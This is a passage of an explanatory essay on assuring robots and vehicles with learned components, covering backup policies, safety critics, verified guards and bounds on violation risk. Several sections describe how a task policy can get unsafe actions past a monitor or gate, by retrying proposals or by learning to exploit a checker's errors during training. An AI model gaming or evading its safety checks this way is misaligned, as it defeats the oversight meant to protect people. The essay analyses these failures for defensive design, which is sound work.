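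Ordinary road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, its vehicles would have to drive about 30 million miles at the higher rate, or 300 million at the lower. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road safety regulator's summary of its investigation, lists only five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, far too few to measure how reliable a response to such collisions is.

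Engineers could have looked for the problem by asking what might be under or beside the taxi after each type of impact. Koopman proposes that the vehicle should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including any who might be underneath. This rule would also cover cases nobody had listed.

### Can a machine always stop?

A machine can't always fall back on stopping or doing nothing, although a small rover that Kim and colleagues tested among three walking people nearly can. It moves at up to 0.8 m/s and can slow down at 2 m/s², so it needs only 16 cm to stop. Once it has stopped, people can walk around it. Somebody could still walk into it, so roboticists often settle for "passive motion safety", which means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens.

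Even for a robot on wheels, it matters where it stops. In the hospital simulation, a robot that stopped in the corridor stayed in the path of the stretchers, which did not slow down. Real hospital staff probably would slow down, but the robot would still delay the response to an emergency.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air at all, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. Doing nothing means flying on, possibly into a hillside. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses "safe periodic sets" instead, in which the aircraft can repeat the same path indefinitely. The simplest such path is a level circle, with a radius of:

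r = v²/(g tan φ)

Here v is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 15 m/s and a bank of 30°, the radius is about 40 m, so the circle is about 80 m wide. If the aircraft flies into a valley narrower than this, and the ground ahead rises faster than it can climb, it may already be in an inevitable collision state while that rising ground is still hundreds of metres away. The switch has to turn the aircraft back before it enters the valley.

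## Does a learned backup only move the trust problem?

Suppose engineers want an aircraft to turn back before it flies into a valley it can't climb out of. The task policy is a neural network that nobody has verified, so they train three more networks as a backup: a critic to recognise such valleys, a model to predict how the aircraft will climb, and a recovery policy to fly the turn. Nobody has verified these networks either.

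### The regress

If engineers can't trust the task policy because it is learned, they seem to have no better reason to trust a learned recovery policy. A good switch could call the recovery policy only where it works, but the switch relies on a learned critic. Engineers could check the critic's scores against a model's predictions, but the model is also learned. They could train another network to detect the model's errors, but then they would have to justify trusting that network. The evidence for each of these components is good performance on past data. If that wasn't enough to trust the task policy, adding more networks with similar evidence doesn't obviously help.

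Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a similar complaint in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* about the AI safety frameworks that companies and governments have written. All but one of the frameworks they examined reduce risk by adjusting the AI model itself, for example by training it further. They say this "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the regress mathematically for hypothetical AI systems that can compute anything a computer can and that rewrite their own code. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is safe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit such a general system must be just as general, so the theorem applies to the supervisor too. Adding a supervisor for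 the supervisor "reproduces the same undecidability at every level and never terminates".

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that the limits of perception lead to a regress. An evaluator that can't tell a glass door from an open doorway can't discover by looking that another system confuses them. To certify that the evaluator sees well enough, engineers would need a sharper evaluator, which would need certifying in turn. The paper calls this regress "ungrounded" and adds that it can cause trouble without being infinite.

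A more practical version of this problem is that a learned critic may be least reliable on the actions it has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns from a recovery policy's own actions. In a task with a bag, the recovery policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic has little or no data on what happens when a robot drags the bag along a table. Once deployed, the critic has to evaluate actions like dragging because the task policy proposes them.

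### Is "learned" the same as "untrustworthy"?

Engineers distrust a large task policy because it is too big to analyse, nobody can write down precisely what it should do, and it must handle more situations than anyone can test. A learned component with a smaller job can be better in all these respects, so the regress argument is wrong to assume that being learned is enough to make a component untrustworthy. Clement and colleagues, for example, proved a property of a trained network for every state in its range, which nobody could do for a network that drives a car through a city.

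Gumbau Mezquita's argument has a similar limit. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides whether any program is safe, but engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a narrow system that no longer changes can keep its safety certificate. A recovery policy that only brakes and is frozen before use is such a system. The switch also only has to check whether the backup could still recover, which is a much smaller job than auditing the task policy.

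The perception argument is harder to answer, but engineers don't have to rely on the machine's sensors. Someone who can't see the glass in a camera image can still touch the door. A crash test also reveals a mistake that every camera-based evaluator missed, if somebody thinks to run the test.

Moving trust is also a normal part of engineering. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of encryption. An encrypted message can cross a network of unreliable or hostile computers without anyone reading it or changing it unnoticed, as long as the programs at the two ends are correct. Encryption moves trust from the whole network to those two programs, which is an improvement because they are small enough to check. The objection therefore has to show that a particular move puts trust somewhere no better than before.

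### Trust the learned part, or guard it?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, contrast two ways to assure a system that contains learned parts. Under the "trustworthiness" view, engineers try to assure the learned parts themselves through better training, testing and analysis. Under the "dependability" view, they treat those parts as untrusted black boxes, give them no credit in the safety argument, and guard them with other components, preferably conventional ones they fully understand.

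Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability view. They think that making opaque AI trustworthy is intrinsically difficult, and that attempts usually provide little credible assurance. Conventional engineering has a much better record. In their 2024 paper, they say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace such accidents to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had properly dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor. This record is a good reason to end the regress with conventional components, although a verified guard can't enforce a requirement that its designers left out.

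Under a strict dependability view, engineers can't rely on a learned backup for safety. They have to show that the machine stays safe even if the backup outputs nonsense. Black-Box Simplex meets this standard if its decision module and model are correct, but Recovery RL does not.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards often need learned perception too. They allow a guard to use AI if it differs enough from the AI in the main system, and they ask that AI-based checkers be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". But demonstrating this requires evidence about a learned component, and providing such evidence was the aim of the trustworthiness view, so the two views are closer in practice than they first appear.

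One answer is the layered design described earlier, in which the safety argument rests on a conventional emergency brake behind the learned guard. This works for the hazards the brake can handle. But the brake doesn't react to a cyclist approaching from the side, so the learned guard is the last layer in that case, and the safety argument has to rely partly on it.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists a learned guard that engineers can't fully verify among its "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a safety argument). One of its suggested remedies is to use only verifiable learning algorithms in guards. That restriction would allow a network like the one Clement and colleagues verified but exclude most networks that interpret camera images.

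### Letting the untrusted system find the evidence

Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the guard its own simple perception doesn't solve the problem for cars, because such a guard can't meet all three of their requirements. They want it to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions.

In snow, for example, flakes reflect lidar beams close to the car. If the guard brakes for any close reflection, it will stop on an empty road. If it ignores close reflections when they make up less than 10% of the total, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. An algorithm that tells snowflakes from motorcycles could avoid both errors, but would probably be too complex to verify.

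Their alternative makes the main system prove to the guard that the road is clear:

1. The main system proposes an action and selects lidar readings that show an open path ahead. It can use any learned software to choose them.
2. The lidar unit has put a digital signature on every reading, so the main system can't invent or alter one.
3. The guard checks the signatures, and checks that the readings reach far enough and cover the path without large gaps.

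In snow, the main system can leave out reflections from snowflakes and submit readings from beams that passed between them. It can't hide a motorcycle this way, because no beam passes through the motorcycle and the guard would find a gap. Checking the evidence is simple enough for a small verified program, even when finding good evidence takes sophisticated perception.

Jackson and colleagues formally verified their lidar check and tried the design on a race car. The design answers the regress for one type of hazard, because the learned perception no longer has to be trusted, although the sensors, brakes and motors still do. The check is also limited to what lidar can measure. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, and the road can be wet even when the path is clear.

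### A guarantee that survives a new task policy

Wan, Xie and colleagues, who proved the limit on switches with ambiguous sensors, also worked out when a safety guarantee stays valid after a change of task policy. Their design has a gate that produces a set of approved actions at each step. If the task policy's proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise a fallback takes over. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of a violation during a run is at most:

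Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

- Γ is the chance that the machine's true state is ever outside the range of states the gate considers possible.
- ε_t is the chance that, at step t, the gate approves an action that is unsafe in at least one of those possible states.
- η is the remaining risk in the safety case for the fallback. It covers both the chance that the fallback fails and the chance that an approved action leads somewhere it can't recover from.

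If none of these errors occurs, every step is either a safe action or a handover that the fallback can manage, so no violation occurs. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of their separate chances.

The bound has no term for the task policy, so it stays the same if engineers retrain that policy, replace it during a run, or install one designed to cause a crash. A bad task policy only makes the fallback take over more often. This is the best reply to the regress, because trust has moved from a large policy that keeps changing to a gate and a fallback that can stay fixed.

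The gate must also have no bypass. If the task policy can sometimes send commands straight to the motors, its quality matters again. Skipping the check when the task policy reports high confidence has the same effect, since a bad policy can also report high confidence.

The fallback's risk, η, remains in the bound as a separate term. Suppose Γ is 10⁻⁴, the ε terms add up to 10⁻⁴ and η is 10⁻³. The bound is then 1.2 × 10⁻³, and even a perfect gate with perfect sensors would reduce it only to 10⁻³. A gate that calculates the approved set exactly, without random sampling, can make every ε zero, but it can't reduce η.

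η is hard to establish for a learned recovery policy because it has to hold for every possible task policy, so a failure rate measured with one task policy isn't enough. η also depends on the number of handovers. Suppose a backup fails independently in one handover in 1,000, whatever state it takes over from. If a task policy causes 100 handovers in a run, the backup has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once. Engineers would have to limit the number of handovers or accept an η of nearly 0.1.

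Checked plans avoid this problem because the learned backup only proposes plans, which must pass a check before the machine uses them. In Black-Box Simplex, the fallback is a stored plan that has already passed the check. η therefore depends on whether the machine can carry out a checked plan safely, and the bound no longer includes the backup's failure rate.

### What happens when an unsafe system can try again

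The theorem requires the whole approved set to be safe, which is stricter than testing proposals one at a time. Wan and colleagues show why with a test that wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. Suppose every action the task policy can think of is unsafe, and it keeps proposing new ones until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals passes is:

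1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one is 0.05 for one unsafe proposal, 0.40 for ten and 0.92 for fifty. This can happen without a malicious task policy, because many modern systems, including Bolla's robot arm, generate several candidates and use the first or best one that passes. If all 16 of the arm's candidates were unsafe, the test would pass at least one with probability 0.56. Bolla's exact simulation avoids this problem as long as its model is right, because it rejects every unsafe movement.

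The errors may not be independent. If the test makes the same mistake about every candidate, the chance that at least one wrongly passes stays at 5% however many are tried. If its mistakes never overlap, the chance is 50% with ten candidates and 100% with twenty. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related can allow at most ten candidates and lower the error rate of each test to 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. With unlimited retries, no fixed error rate above zero can guarantee that limit.

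Training can cause the same problem more slowly. A task policy rewarded for speed will tend to discover fast actions that the gate wrongly approves. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, concludes that average accuracy is therefore the wrong standard for a gate. A checker that sorts old recordings can tolerate scattered errors, but one small region of wrong approvals can make a gate useless if the task policy finds it.

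The survey also finds that the checkers that are easiest and quickest to consult tend to be the least credible, which is a problem for a gate that must decide within milliseconds. However, it notes that researchers have mostly studied checker exploitation in language models and have hardly measured it in robots. It proposes testing a policy's approved behaviour with a panel of checkers that the policy never trained against. A high rejection rate would suggest that the policy has learned to satisfy its own checker rather than to do the task.

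### A better driver in a less safe car

Many real monitors miss some dangers, so they don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested how improving the task policy affects such a monitor. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it during training. Their monitor used conventional software and its own lidar, and applied the brakes when it detected a likely collision.

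Each version drove the same 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed every crash with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds, and counted how many it prevented. The table compares two versions in the scenarios with extra traffic.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
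| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Driving on its own, the later version had 26% fewer crashes than the earlier one, but with the monitor on, it had 18% more. It had learned to avoid many of the dangers that the monitor could handle, and a larger share of those that remained were too hard for the monitor.

Engineers who tested the monitor once and reused the result for the later version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over all four levels of traffic, but the actual figure was 0.174.

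These cars crashed far more often than any real product would, and Terrosi and colleagues say the study proves only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Every version of the car was also safer with the monitor than without it. The study is still a useful warning because the monitor's measured performance didn't carry over to a new task policy, even though the monitor was simple and conventional and had a separate sensor.

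This doesn't contradict the separation theorem, whose bound holds for the worst possible task policy. If a monitor misses some dangers, the worst policy is one that causes only those dangers, so the monitor might prevent nothing. The guarantee that holds for any task policy is therefore very weak, and the measured crash rate can rise or fall with each new version of the policy.

### What engineers trust in each design

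A design's trusted base shows where the trust has moved. All the designs below also depend on correct safety limits, good enough sensors, and brakes or motors that respond as expected.

| Design | What else must be right | What engineers no longer have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | The task policy, in every state it meets | Nothing |
| Verified simple backup | The backup's proof and code, its recoverable set, the switch and the model | The task policy |
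| Learned backup with learned switch | The recovery policy and the safety critic, in the states that this task policy leads to | The task policy's actions, but only where the critic recognises danger |
| Learned backup with checked plans | The plan check, the model, the test of each plan's end state, the first plan, and the hardware that stores and runs plans | The task policy and the backup |

The design with no backup has the shortest list of things to establish, so counting components is a poor way to compare designs. A longer list is better if each item is easier to establish. *Physical AI* adds that a learned component with the power to permit actions needs evidence that its scores match real risks, that its tests cover the conditions of use, and that it responds in time. A conventional threshold on a known quantity needs less evidence.

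The last row assumes that engineers understand the model used for checking. If that model is a neural network, as in JEPA-Shield, the same trust problem applies to it, and the engineers need separate evidence that its predictions are accurate.

### Which conditions does a learned backup meet?

Moving trust to a new component is most likely to help under these conditions:

- It has a narrower job than the task policy.
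- Engineers can check it more easily.
- The evidence for it stays valid when the task policy changes.
- It fails for different reasons.

A learned backup, typically triggered by a learned critic, usually has a narrower job than the task policy. But that job can still be hard, as the weak backup for the simulated robot Ant showed.

A learned backup is only partly easier to check than the policy it backs up. Engineers can usually see whether a recovery worked, and in a simulator they can repeat it thousands of times, but they rarely have a proof that it will work. The critic, which scores risk, is harder to check than the backup because nobody can directly observe whether a score was right. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that learned critics often give an uncalibrated substitute for the probability of staying safe. Recovery RL's discounted scores are an example. *FAITH* (2026), which trains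 a critic and a backup together, calls its critic's output "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate".

The evidence for a learned backup often becomes outdated when the task policy changes. In Ant, the backup failed over three times as often with one task policy as with another. The critic can become outdated too. Goodall and Belardinelli note that Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the combined system, in which the task policy and the backup take turns. If engineers retrain the task policy, the critic's scores still apply to the old combination.

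Some newer critics depend less on the task policy. *FAITH* estimates the risk of an action assuming that the backup acts afterwards, so the correct score doesn't depend on what the task policy would do next. The training data still come from the task policy's behaviour, so the method keeps a large store of old experience to retain unsafe and borderline cases as that behaviour changes. This makes the critic more stable, but a new task policy can still take the machine into states that the store doesn't contain.

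Engineers seldom show that a learned backup fails for different reasons than the task policy. The two often share a simulator, a camera encoder or a definition of "unsafe". Failing for different reasons can matter more than being small, well-tested and stable, because a backup is useless if it fails whenever the task policy does.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) offers a measure that helps engineers look for such gaps. Engineers list the critical hazards and count how many have a barrier that works without the task policy, such as a mechanical stop, a speed limiter or an independently tested safety filter. If a robot arm has 20 critical hazards and 15 have such a barrier, coverage is 75%, and protection against the other five still depends on the learned task policy.

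Counting barriers can overstate the protection a learned backup adds. A safety filter can run without the task policy but still use the same camera encoder, so if the encoder misses an object, both could fail. Engineers would have to record what each barrier shares with the task policy as well as whether the barrier exists. They would also have to keep the record current, because a new camera, a software update or a rearranged workspace can invalidate the evidence for a barrier even if the barrier itself hasn't changed.
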